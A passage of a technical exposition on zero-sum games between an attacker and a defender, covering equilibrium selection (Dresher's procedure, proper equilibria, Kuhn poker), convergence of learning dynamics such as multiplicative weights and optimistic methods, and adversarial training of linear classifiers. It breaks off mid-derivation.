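Repeating the procedure matters when one mistake loses the attacker the same amount whatever the defender does. Suppose a fourth attack gives the defender −½ whether it plays D1 or D2. This attack is a mistake because a1 would have held the defender to −1, and it is the smallest mistake available. In the first round the defender can guarantee −½ with any *p*, so that round rules out no mixture. The second round removes the fourth attack and selects *p* = ½ as before.

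Eric van Damme proved that the proper equilibria of a zero-sum game, as Myerson defined them, are exactly the strategy pairs that result when both players use Dresher's procedure. Miltersen and Sørensen cite this as Theorem 3.5.5 of van Damme's monograph on Nash equilibria. The theorem also implies that the proper equilibria are all the pairings of a strategy from one player's polytope with a strategy from the other's, so they remain interchangeable.

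As Dresher and van Damme described it, the procedure lists all the corners of the optimal set in each round, of which there can be exponentially many. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid this by adding the constraints that define the optimal set to the next linear program. Each round then requires solving two linear programs of roughly the original size, one to find the best guarantee and one to find which attacks are still mistakes. Every round removes at least one attack, so there are at most as many rounds as the attacker has pure strategies. For a game written out as a matrix, finding a proper strategy therefore takes only moderately more computation than finding an arbitrary minimax strategy.

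### Situations that a minimax attacker never creates

In a game with several moves, the attacker's mistakes can lead to positions that would never arise in equilibrium. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains why the equilibrium condition barely constrains play in those positions. The condition requires a strategy to be optimal when judged from the start of the game. A player must therefore play optimally in every situation that arises with positive probability, but a situation with probability zero does not affect the expected payoff, however badly the player would handle it.

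The attacker must still not gain by creating the situation. Suppose the value of a game is 0 and an attacker's blunder gives the defender a position from which it could secure 100. A minimax defender may give up all 100 points, as long as it doesn't end up below 0. Miltersen and Sørensen say such a player will "gladly give back" any gift from the opponent. The standard linear program for poker-like games, due to Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, can return such strategies, so the problem is a practical one.

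Selten's subgame perfection (1965) covers the simplest cases. A subgame is the part of a game that follows a position both players can identify, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame. When nothing is hidden, as in chess, working backwards from the final positions finds such strategies. In the example above, a subgame-perfect defender would secure the 100.

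The usual criticism of subgame perfection, which van Damme reviews at length, is that it requires players to assume that an opponent who has just blundered will play perfectly from then on. This criticism is weaker in zero-sum games, because a subgame-perfect defender plays a minimax strategy in each subgame, which guarantees it at least the value of that subgame however the opponent plays. If the opponent blunders again, the defender may miss a chance to profit from the second blunder, but it keeps its gain from the first.

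Hidden information is harder to handle. In poker, a player facing a bet doesn't know the opponent's card, so the rest of the hand is not a subgame and subgame perfection doesn't apply to it. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, modified the standard linear program so that its strategies are also sensible in such situations. These strategies can still behave oddly, as in their game "Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning". Bob hides a penny, which Alice wins if she correctly guesses heads or tails. Before she guesses, he may openly give her a second penny as a present, though he should never do so. Standard software produced a minimax strategy in which Alice randomizes her guess if she gets no present, but always guesses heads if she does. If Bob hides tails and gives the present, Alice ends up with one penny, which is more than the half-penny she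 expects in equilibrium. The strategy is therefore still part of an equilibrium, because Bob gains nothing by giving the present. But randomizing after the present would have guaranteed Alice an average of one and a half pennies. Among the standard criteria that Miltersen and Sørensen knew of, only proper equilibrium requires her to randomize there.

Their algorithm finds a proper strategy for such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, or in linear time if nothing is hidden from the players. In one example, player 1 chooses between two positions. Player 2 can hold her to 0 in both, but a blunder by player 2 gives her 1 in the upper position and 2 in the lower. The proper strategy chooses the upper position two-thirds of the time, because an opponent with limited time to practise would prepare only for the lower one if player 1 always chose it. With these odds, a player 2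 who blunders in only one of the positions loses ⅔ on average, whichever position it is. By the same reasoning, a player using the proper strategy in tic-tac-toe opens in the centre only one time in 13.

### Mistakes in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, the first player's minimax strategies all guarantee an expected payoff of −1/18 and differ only in α, the probability of bluffing with a jack. This probability also determines how often the player bets with a king or calls with a queen. After passing, the first player always calls a bet with a king and folds a jack. The second player has only one minimax strategy. With a king, the second player always bets or calls. With a queen, the second player passes after a pass and calls a bet one time in three. With a jack, the second player bluffs after a pass one time in three and folds to a bet.

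Suppose the second player makes the mistake of calling every bet with a jack, a card that can't win a showdown. The deal that gives the first player a king and the second a jack comes up one time in six. The first player then bets with probability 3α, and the call raises its winnings from 1 chip to 2. No other deal changes, because the first player never bets a queen. Its average payoff per hand is therefore

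$$-\tfrac{1}{18}+\tfrac16\cdot 3\alpha \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{18}+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Both strategies are minimax, but against an opponent who makes this mistake, the first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand at α = 0, while it wins 1/9 at α = 1/3.

The same calculation for the other mistakes available to the second player gives these gains above −1/18:

| Second player's mistake | Gain per hand | α = 0 | α = 1/6 | α = 1/3 |
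|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with a jack | α/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Folds a king to a bet | α/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Bets a queen after a pass | (1 − 3α)/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Passes a king after a pass | (1 + 3α)/18 | 1/18 | 1/12 | 1/9 |

Dresher's procedure maximizes the smallest of these gains, which gives α = 1/6. The second player then loses exactly 1/12 for any of the four mistakes, and loses that amount for each one if they make several.

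The table omits calling too often with a queen because no minimax strategy profits from it. A second player who always calls with a queen loses more chips to the first player's kings but catches more of its jack bluffs. A failed bluff leaves the first player 3 chips worse off than a successful one, and a called king earns it 1 extra chip. The two effects cancel because the first player bets kings three times as often as jacks. To profit from the extra calls, the first player would have to bluff less without betting its kings less, and so give up its guarantee against a second player who adapts.

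Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, compared two computed strategies for the first player, with bluffing frequencies of 0.180 and 0.068. Against opponents who folded or called too often, the strategy that bluffed more did at least as well in every case, by up to 0.0181 chips per hand, about a third of the size of the game's value. This fits the table, where each mistake in response to a bet earns the first player α/2. The ranking would reverse against an opponent who habitually bet queens after a pass, so frequent bluffing isn't better in general.

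### Relying on a model of the attacker

One objection is that any choice among minimax strategies depends on a guess about how attackers err, and minimax play was attractive because it needed no such guess. Even Dresher's procedure assumes that attackers who err will choose the mistake that hurts them least, which attackers who err out of ignorance may not do. If nine out of ten mistakes in the D1/D2 game are a3, D1 gains an average of 0.9 per mistake and the half-and-half mixture only 0.5. A developer with reliable data showing this pattern should prefer D1. Leal found a similar dependence in two small matrix games, where one of two equilibrium strategies did better against 17 of 25 flawed opponents and the other did better against the rest.

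A wrong guess about the attacker doesn't weaken the defender's worst-case guarantee, because each of these criteria selects from within the optimal set. If the developer picks D1 and the attackers turn out to favour a2, the defender earns 0 from those mistakes instead of ½ or 1, but it still never averages less than −1. A defender that leaves the optimal set to exploit a habit loses that guarantee. Since the developer has to deploy some strategy, even a rough model of the attacker is better than letting the linear program's solver break the tie arbitrarily.

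This reply is sound when the strategies tie exactly, but it means the criteria can't help when they nearly tie. In the version of the D1/D2 game where D2 earns −0.99 against a1, all the criteria must select D2, even though it earns 0 against a3. An equal mixture of D1 and D2 would lower the guarantee by only 0.005 and raise the payoff from the worst mistake from 0 to ½. Many developers would accept that trade, but to justify it they need an estimate of how often attackers make mistakes, which a minimax analysis does not provide.

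## Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Dresher's procedure and the other selection criteria can be used only if someone can compute the equilibria. Linear programming can do this for a small payoff matrix. Nobody can write out the payoff matrix of a game between neural networks, so developers improve both players in small steps and hope that the process settles. It may not settle even in very simple games with one equilibrium.

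### Gradient steps on the payoff *xy*

Suppose the defender chooses any number *x*, the attacker chooses any number *y*, and the defender's payoff is *xy*. If *x* is not 0, the attacker can make the payoff as negative as it likes. The defender can therefore guarantee the game's value of 0 only by choosing *x* = 0, and the same reasoning gives *y* = 0 for the attacker. This is matching pennies with *x* = 2*p* − 1 and *y* = 2*q* − 1, except that *p* and *q* no longer have to lie between 0 and 1.

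Suppose both players move at the same time, each a little way in the direction that improves its own payoff. With step size η, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,x_t .$$

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore increases the distance from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium about one and a half times in 100 steps and ends up 1.64 times as far away as it started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. At η = 0.01, the same amount of rotation takes 1,000 steps and increases the distance by about 5%. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) cite this game in *Last-Iterate Convergence* as a trivial case in which the method, usually called gradient descent-ascent, can diverge.

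Taking turns helps a little. If the attacker responds to the defender's new number *x*ₜ₊₁ instead of the old one, the quantity *x*² + *y*² + η*xy* never changes. The pair then stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium, without diverging or reaching it.

### Why averages converge when strategies do not

Start the simultaneous version at (1, 0) with η = 0.1. After 100 steps, the latest pair is 1.64 from the equilibrium, but the average of the first 100 pairs is only 0.26 from it, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel. (With a fixed step and unlimited numbers, the spiral eventually grows so fast that the average diverges too.)

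In matrix games, where strategies are probabilities, there is a general theorem behind this. A player's regret is the difference between what its best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight and what it actually earned. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does. Suppose that after *T* rounds the players' regrets per round are *r*₁ and *r*₂, their average strategies are *x̄* and *ȳ*, and the defender has earned *ū* per round. By the definition of regret,

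$$\max_x x^{\mathsf T}A\bar y \;=\; \bar u+r_1,\qquad \min_y \bar x^{\mathsf T}Ay \;=\; \bar u-r_2 .$$

The left-hand maximum is at least *v*\*, because the defender can always guarantee at least that payoff. So *ū* is at least *v*\* − *r*₁, and the worst-case payoff of *x̄* is at least *v*\* − *r*₁ − *r*₂. The average defender's exploitability is then at most the sum of the two regrets, which goes to zero. The argument does not constrain the latest strategies.

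The players' strategies can keep changing forever. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a family of no-regret methods in which each player chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes its total past payoff minus a penalty on extreme strategies (the regularizer). One such method is multiplicative weights, which repeatedly multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In continuous time, the regret per unit of time falls as fast as 1/*t*. But if some equilibrium gives every action of both players positive probability, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

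The proof combines two facts. First, the dynamics preserve volume when described by the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs. Each player's differences change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so a set of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. Second, a measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant along every trajectory, which keeps the trajectory in a bounded region. For multiplicative weights, this measure is the sum of the two players' KL divergences from equilibrium to current strategy. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, these two facts imply that almost every trajectory keeps returning close to its starting point.

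If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then wander among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues write that such a process can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in pure strategies. This is slightly too strong, because the process also converges in the D1/D2 game. In that game, a1 beats the attacker's other options by at least one point whatever the defender does, so under multiplicative weights the probabilities of a2 and a3 shrink exponentially. D1 and D2 perform differently only against those two attacks, so the cumulative difference between their payoffs stays finite, and the defender converges to a mixture that depends on where it started. The process therefore converges in this game, which has a whole segment of minimax defenders, but circles forever in matching pennies, which has only one.

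Real algorithms take discrete steps, which can drive play away from an equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that when an equilibrium uses every action, multiplicative weights moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. This is the matrix-game version of the factor 1 + η². The result also holds for step sizes that decrease over time and for players who use different regularizers. Near the boundary in matching pennies, at least one player almost always shows the same side, which makes that player about as exploitable as the game allows.

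This matters because developers normally deploy the last network. Zhang (2026) points out in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* that players who learn and deploy at the same time need guarantees for their current strategies, which an average over past play does not provide. Poker solvers can average their strategies because they store them as explicit tables of probabilities. For neural networks, the equivalent is to keep every network from the training run and pick one at random for each use. The theorem about average strategies doesn't cover averaging the networks' weights, because a network's output is not linear in its weights.

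*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty in matrix games by having each player play the running average of the strategies that a no-regret algorithm proposes. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so a player who sees the payoffs against two successive averages can work out the payoffs against the opponent's latest proposal: *Ay*ₜ = *t·Aȳ*ₜ − (*t* − 1)·*Aȳ*ₜ₋₁. The algorithms therefore learn as if their proposals were being played, and the usual guarantee for the average of those proposals applies to the strategies the players use. After *T* rounds with *d* actions per player, the exploitability is at most of order (log *d*)/*T*. Cai and colleagues require the bound to hold at every round, which rules out cycling for *T* − 1 rounds and switching to the average in the last one. The method depends on linearity,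 so it doesn't transfer directly to the parameters of a network.

### Looking one step ahead

Gradient descent-ascent overshoots because each player responds to where the opponent was. Extragradient methods correct for this with a trial step. Both players compute where an ordinary step would take them, look up the gradients there, and then apply those gradients from their original positions. On the payoff *xy*, this gives

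$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,(y_t-\eta x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,(x_t+\eta y_t),$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium changes by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step. With η = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times the original, where the plain method gave 1.64. The new terms −η²*x* and −η²*y* pull both players inwards.

Optimistic methods achieve nearly the same effect with one gradient per step. They use twice the latest gradient minus the previous one, which in effect predicts that the gradient will change again as it just did. On the *xy* game with η = 0.1, this also shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1% per step.

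Both ideas also work for multiplicative weights. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that the last strategies of the optimistic version converge to the equilibrium if it is unique, the starting probabilities are uniform and the step size is small enough. In the first stage of their proof, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies falls by at least a fixed amount per step. In the second, near the equilibrium, the update becomes a contraction, which brings nearby points closer together. The second stage can't work in this form if there are several equilibria, because the update doesn't move an equilibrium, so neighbouring equilibria on a segment stay the same distance apart.

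Daskalakis and Panageas defend the assumption by noting that almost every payoff matrix satisfies it, but this helps little with structured payoffs, where exact ties are common.

Several later results don't assume a unique equilibrium. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, show that a family of optimistic methods reaches a pair of strategies within ε of equilibrium in on the order of 1/ε² iterations, however many equilibria there are. They first bound the sum of the squared distances between successive strategies. Because this sum is finite, the strategies must at some point nearly stop moving, and for these methods a pair that has nearly stopped is close to equilibrium. Cai and colleagues report that the last strategies of the extragradient and optimistic gradient methods approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√*T* after *T* iterations,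 the best possible rate for those two methods.

Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analyze a method that takes a very large trial step, which makes the trial strategy almost a best response, and then a smaller real step. They show that it approaches an approximate equilibrium at a geometric rate, cutting the error by a constant factor per step, whether or not the equilibrium is unique. To prove that this rate continues all the way to the exact equilibrium, they have to assume that there is only one.

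An algorithm can be proven to converge and still take too long to be useful in practice. Optimistic multiplicative weights converges at a geometric rate when the equilibrium is unique, but the constants depend on the game, and Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that no rate holds uniformly over games. For any number of training steps, there is a payoff matrix for which the last strategies are still far from equilibrium.

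Most of these results also assume that each player sees the exact payoff of every action. In Zhang's setting, the players see only one noisy payoff per round, along with the opponent's action. His algorithm ensures that at every round *t*, the two players' combined possible gain from deviating is at most roughly √(*d*/*t*), up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of actions. No algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 actions, reducing the gain to 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, before counting constant and logarithmic factors, which are considerable.

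### Converging to the set or to a point in it

When a game has many equilibria, "converges to equilibrium" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the distance from the players' strategies to the set of equilibria goes to zero. In the stronger sense, the strategies approach one particular equilibrium. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* that in a finite game the weaker sense is equivalent to exploitability going to zero for both players, and that it does not imply the stronger one.

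A learner in the D1/D2 game whose attacker has settled on a1 could change its probability of playing D1 by 1/*t* at step *t*, raising it until it reaches 1, then lowering it until it reaches 0, and so on. Its exploitability is zero at every step, and its steps shrink towards zero. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, so the learner moves back and forth forever. The sum of its squared steps is finite, so the kind of bound that Anagnostides and colleagues prove doesn't rule out this behaviour. The learner's guarantee stays the same throughout, but whether the developer ships something like D1 or something like D2 depends on when training stops.

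Nguyen and colleagues prove the stronger kind of convergence for two versions of regret matching, the method behind many poker programs, without assuming that the equilibrium is unique. A player using regret matching plays each action in proportion to how much better it would have done than the player's actual play. One version, which they introduce, adds half of the latest round's regret as a forecast of the next round's. When the players update in turn, some subsequence of their strategies approaches an equilibrium, and they show that the rest of the sequence must then approach the same one. Two earlier methods also converge this way when both players update at once, but their step sizes have to be tuned to the scale of the payoffs.

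The order of updates can determine whether training converges. Nguyen and colleagues take rock-paper-scissors and add a fourth action that is worse than the others. The only equilibrium is to mix rock, paper and scissors equally. The fourth action only moves the players away from their uniform starting point. After one simultaneous update, both play the four actions with probabilities 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%, and they never use the fourth again. If the players take turns, the half-forecast method converges to the equilibrium. If they update simultaneously from the same initial settings, their combined gain from deviating never settles below 1/√3, or about 0.58, in a game where a win is worth 1.

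In practice, the last strategies often do better than this theory suggests. Nguyen and colleagues tested 15 benchmark games, with turn-taking throughout, and on most of them the last strategies were much less exploitable than the plain averages, which still include poor early play.

### A linear classifier that never settles

In adversarial training proper, the attacker perturbs data, which adds another complication. Balcan and colleagues study a simple linear game of this kind. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a list of features. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature *i* has mean *yμ*ᵢ. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum *w*ᵀ*x*. Its loss is max(0, 1 − *y w*ᵀ*x*), averaged over the data, plus a penalty on the squared weights. The attacker may shift every feature of every example by up to ε. Balcan and colleagues call a feature robust if |*μ*ᵢ|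 exceeds ε and non-robust otherwise.

The worst attack on a linear classifier shifts each feature by the full ε, against the sign of its weight for examples labelled +1 and with the sign for examples labelled −1. The shift is the same for every example with a given label, so the attack moves each class as a whole towards the decision boundary.

Suppose the adversary's budget is 0.3 and a non-robust feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class. Because the feature's average is higher in the positive class, a classifier trained on clean data may give it a positive weight.

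1. The attacker shifts the feature by −0.3 in the positive class and +0.3 in the negative class. The averages become −0.2 and +0.2.
2. The classifier trains on this data, in which the feature points the wrong way, and gives it a negative weight.
3. The attacker reverses its shifts. The averages become 0.4 and −0.4.
4. The classifier now sees a feature that looks four times as informative as it really is, and gives it a positive weight again.

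The attack can only reduce the average of a robust feature with mean 0.5 to 0.2, so the average stays positive. Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on any non-robust feature becomes zero or changes sign in the next round. The classifier's weights must therefore change from round to round by at least as much as the weight it puts on non-robust features.

The weights could still converge if the classifier's weights on non-robust features gradually shrank to zero. In the data covered by the non-convergence theorem, one robust feature agrees with the label with probability *p*, and many non-robust features are weakly informative, with positive means below half the attacker's budget and bounded variances. If there are enough of these weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier keeps a non-negligible amount of weight on them in every round, and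 alternating best responses never converge.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, in which the classifier puts no weight on any non-robust feature. Unlike the worst-case attack of steps 1 and 3, the equilibrium attack shifts the example feature by only 0.1, just enough to bring both class averages to zero. The feature then carries no signal, so the classifier ignores it. Any shift of an ignored feature causes the same loss, so the attacker can't gain by changing the shift, but it also has no incentive to keep it at 0.1. If the attacker stops shifting ignored features, for instance, the 0.1 average reappears and the classifier can lower its loss by using the feature again.

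All equilibria have the same classifier. Equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so the classifier from one equilibrium is also a best response to the attack from any other, and the penalty on large weights makes the best response to any fixed attack unique. Even so, training by best responses may never reach this classifier.

Balcan and colleagues compare this procedure with one they call optimal adversarial training, which puts the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimizes the result:

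$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^{\mathsf T}x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. On average, a unit of weight on a feature with mean *μ* gains *μ* and costs ε, so a non-robust feature is never worth using. They prove that the minimizer ignores all of them.

In a synthetic experiment with 2,000 features, the robust feature was right 70% of the time. The weak features had a mean of 0.01, and the attack budget was 0.02. The optimal classifier reached about 70% accuracy with and without attacks, the most the robust feature allows. The classifier trained by alternating responses scored 100% on clean data and 0% under attack.

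A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones showed a milder version of the same problem. With a budget of 64/255 of the pixel range and five gradient steps per round, the alternating method's weights changed by around 0.3 per round, almost three times as much as the optimal version's. After ten rounds, the alternating method classified about 20% of the images robustly, and the optimal version about 80%. At a budget of 96/255, the figures were 0% and about 50%, and at 128/255 both methods failed completely.

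The non-convergence theorem is a reason not to train to completion on a fixed set of adversarial examples, but it is little evidence against adversarial training as people practise it. When Balcan and colleagues took only one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 20. Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, but by Danskin's theorem the first step after each attack is the same in both methods. From the second step on, the alternating method adapts to an outdated attack. The standard procedure, used by Mądry and colleagues, avoids this problem because it updates the network once per attack.

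### When the payoff is neither convex nor concave

The convergence proofs for matrix games rely on payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy. Many of them extend to losses that are convex for the defender and concave for the attacker, but a neural network's loss is neither. Fasoulakis and colleagues cite both positive and negative results for some problems outside the convex-concave class, and there is no general guarantee of convergence.

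A Nash equilibrium between a single network and a single attack may not exist. Suppose the defender chooses a number θ, the attacker chooses a number *a* between −1 and 1, and the loss is (θ − *a*)². The defender's worst-case loss is (1 + |θ|)², so its minimax choice is θ = 0. The attacker's best response to that is 1 or −1. If it picks 1, the defender's best response is θ = 1, the attacker's best response to that is −1, and the cycle continues. The loss is convex in θ but not concave in *a*, and the attacker's best response is always an endpoint. An equilibrium exists only if the attacker randomizes equally between 1 and −1.

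Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) found that generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data, can also lack a Nash equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues cite a similar result for classifiers by Pinot and colleagues (2020), who found that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker that leaves an example unchanged when attacking it wouldn't change the prediction.

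Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) proposed a more suitable target for training, the local minimax point. Their definition keeps the order of moves in adversarial training, where the attacker sees the defender's choice. A pair (θ\*, *a*\*) qualifies if, for every small enough distance δ and all θ and *a* within δ of the pair,

$$L(\theta^*,a)\;\le\;L(\theta^*,a^*)\;\le\;\max_{|a'-a^*|\le h(\delta)}L(\theta,a'),$$

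where *h*(δ) shrinks to zero along with δ. The first inequality means that no nearby attack is worse for the defender. The second means that the defender can't reduce its loss by a small change once the attacker has made a small adjustment in reply. A Nash equilibrium would require the second inequality to hold with the attack frozen at *a*\*.

The loss −θ² + 4θ*a* − *a*², which the defender minimizes over θ and the attacker maximizes over *a*, shows the difference between a Nash equilibrium and a local minimax point. If the attack stays at *a* = 0, the loss is −θ², so the defender can lower it by moving θ away from 0 in either direction. This means (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But if the attacker gives its best reply to each θ, which is *a* = 2θ, the loss becomes 3θ². The defender then does best at θ = 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

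Whether gradient steps find this point depends on the players' speeds. If both use the same small step size, they spiral away from it, as in the *xy* game. If the attacker's steps are larger than the defender's, and both are small enough, they spiral in towards it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan prove more generally that when the attacker is fast enough, the stable end points of gradient descent-ascent are local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. In adversarial training, the attacker is much faster than the defender because it takes many steps for each update of the network.

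Even a fast attacker can fail if it searches only near its current attack. In the (θ − *a*)² game, the minimax choice θ = 0 is not part of any local minimax point. If the current attack is 1, the defender lowers its loss by moving towards 1, and no small change to the attack offsets this. The attacker would have to jump to −1, which a local search will not find. This is a reason to restart the attack from random points.

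Now suppose the attacker always finds its best response, and the defender takes one gradient step with step size η after each attack. Once the defender is near 0, it steps back and forth across 0 and stays within 2η of it. With η = 0.01, its worst-case loss is at most about 1.04, compared with a minimum of 1. The attacks keep switching between 1 and −1, and the pair never reaches an equilibrium because none exists for single attacks, but the final defender is nearly minimax whenever training stops.

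## What decides which equilibrium a training method selects

When a game has many equilibria, something other than the minimax criterion must determine which one a training method settles on. In the D1/D2 game, D1 and D2 earn the same once the attacker plays only a1, so the payoffs no longer favour either. The defender's final mixture then depends on where it started, how it updated in the early rounds, and any penalty the developer added to the payoff.

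### The starting point

Plain gradient play can change the defender's strategy only until the attacker stops using a2 and a3. Suppose the defender starts by playing D1 with probability 0.9, the attacker starts by mixing its three attacks equally, and both use multiplicative weights in continuous time. Against this defender, a2 is a smaller mistake than a3, so the attacker abandons a2 more slowly, and its remaining use of a2 moves the defender slightly towards D2. The defender ends up playing D1 with probability about 0.87. If it had started at 0.5, it would have stayed there.

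*On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) proves a more general result for games in which players choose real numbers of any size instead of probabilities. For example, suppose the defender chooses *x*₁ and *x*₂, the attacker chooses *y*, and the payoff is *x*₁*y*. In equilibrium, *x*₁ and *y* are 0, while *x*₂ can be anything. Under continuous-time gradient play, *x*₁ and *y* circle around 0 forever, and *x*₂ never moves because it doesn't affect the payoff. The average strategies therefore converge to the equilibrium closest to the starting point.

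Bailey shows that this always happens in such games. The players stay at a constant distance from every equilibrium, so they can't move in the direction of the line joining any two equilibria. The argument can fail for probabilities, which cannot go below zero.

### The update rule

Suppose the attacker plays a3 once, by mistake, and a1 forever after, while the defender starts with an equal mixture. D1 earns one point more than D2 in the first round, and the two earn the same from then on. Different update rules turn this one history into very different defenders:

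| Defender's update rule | Long-run probability of D1 |
|---|---|
| Gradient step of size 0.5, adjusted so that the probabilities sum to 1 | 0.75 |
| Multiplicative weights with step size 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Regret matching | 1 |
| Fictitious play | 1 |

In fictitious play, each player best responds to the average of the opponent's past actions and learns the average of its own. A one-point lead makes D1 the best response forever. Regret matching also ends at D1, because D2 has done worse than the defender's actual play and so gets no weight. If the attacker's mistake had been a2, both methods would have ended at D2.

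Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) applies regret matching to games with several moves. For each action at each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the current mixture. It weights each amount by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead to that decision point. Regret matching on these totals gives the next strategy, and the final output is the average of all the strategies. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every round and gives later strategies more weight in the average.

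### Averaging

Averaging makes the strategies converge in Bailey's example, but it doesn't always have this effect. The average strategies in fictitious play approach the set of equilibria in every finite zero-sum game, but Moon proves that in some games they never converge to a single equilibrium, whatever rule the players use to break ties.

The *c* = ¼ version of the D1/D2 game, where the minimax strategies play D1 with probability between ¼ and ¾, is one of these games. While the defender's average is inside this range, the attacker plays a1. D1 and D2 score equally against a1, so whichever was ahead stays ahead and the defender keeps playing it. If D1 is ahead, the average rises past ¾. The attacker then switches to a2, against which only D2 scores, until D2 takes the lead and the average starts to fall. Falling from ¾ to ¼ takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it,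 so each swing takes longer than the last without getting smaller. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the average kept swinging between the two ends.

Moon's theorem requires that the player start outside its equilibrium set and that every minimax strategy use every action. The original D1/D2 game doesn't meet the second condition, because playing only D1 is a minimax strategy. Fictitious play converges in that game, but an early mistake by the attacker can decide whether it converges to D1 or D2.

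### Why a penalty makes the equilibrium unique

Developers can remove this dependence on early accidents by adding a regularizer, a penalty for moving away from a chosen reference policy. Let ρ be the defender's reference, σ the attacker's, and τ the strength of the penalty. The penalized game is

$$\max_x\min_y\; x^{\mathsf T}Ay-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,\rho)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\sigma),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_i x_i\log\frac{x_i}{\rho_i}.$$

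The KL divergence is zero when *x* equals ρ and positive otherwise. It is also strictly convex, so if two different defenders were both best, a strategy midway between them would have a better guarantee than either, as with strictly convex losses. The defender's solution is therefore unique, and so is the attacker's, by the same argument.

The two solutions satisfy

$$x_i\;\propto\;\rho_i\,e^{(Ay)_i/\tau},\qquad y_j\;\propto\;\sigma_j\,e^{-(x^{\mathsf T}A)_j/\tau}.$$

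Each player shifts probability from its reference towards actions with high expected payoffs against the other's strategy, and a smaller τ makes the shift larger. If the reference is uniform over *n* actions, KL(*x*‖ρ) equals log *n* minus the entropy of *x*, which measures how evenly *x* spreads its probability. The penalty then rewards higher entropy, and economists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) uses the uniqueness of this equilibrium to infer players' payoffs from their observed behaviour.

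In the D1/D2 game with uniform references, the defender plays D1 with probability 0.5 at every penalty strength τ. If the defender's reference is instead (0.9, 0.1) and the attacker's stays uniform, the defender plays D1 with probability 0.886 at τ = 0.5, 0.898 at τ = 0.2 and 0.900 at τ = 0.1.

A penalty also makes the defender's strategy change gradually when payoffs are nearly tied. Lowering D2's payoff against a1 from −0.99 to −1.01 switches the minimax strategy from D2 alone to D1 alone. With τ = 0.1 and uniform references, the same change only raises the probability of D1 from 0.475 to about 0.525. A developer who cannot measure payoffs to within 0.01 may well prefer a method whose result is less sensitive to such small differences.

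### The limit of a vanishing penalty

As τ goes to zero, the penalized game approaches the original one, but the effect of the reference does not disappear. Let (*x*τ, *y*τ) solve the penalized game, and let (*x*\*, *y*\*) be any equilibrium of the original game. The defender's solution is at least as good a reply to *y*τ as *x*\* is, and *x*\* earns at least *v*\* against anything. So

$$x_\tau^{\mathsf T}Ay_\tau-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(x_\tau\|\rho)\;\ge\;v^*-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|\rho).$$

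For the attacker, the same reasoning gives

$$x_\tau^{\mathsf T}Ay_\tau+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(y_\tau\|\sigma)\;\le\;v^*+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(y^*\|\sigma).$$

Subtracting the first line from the second and dividing by τ leaves

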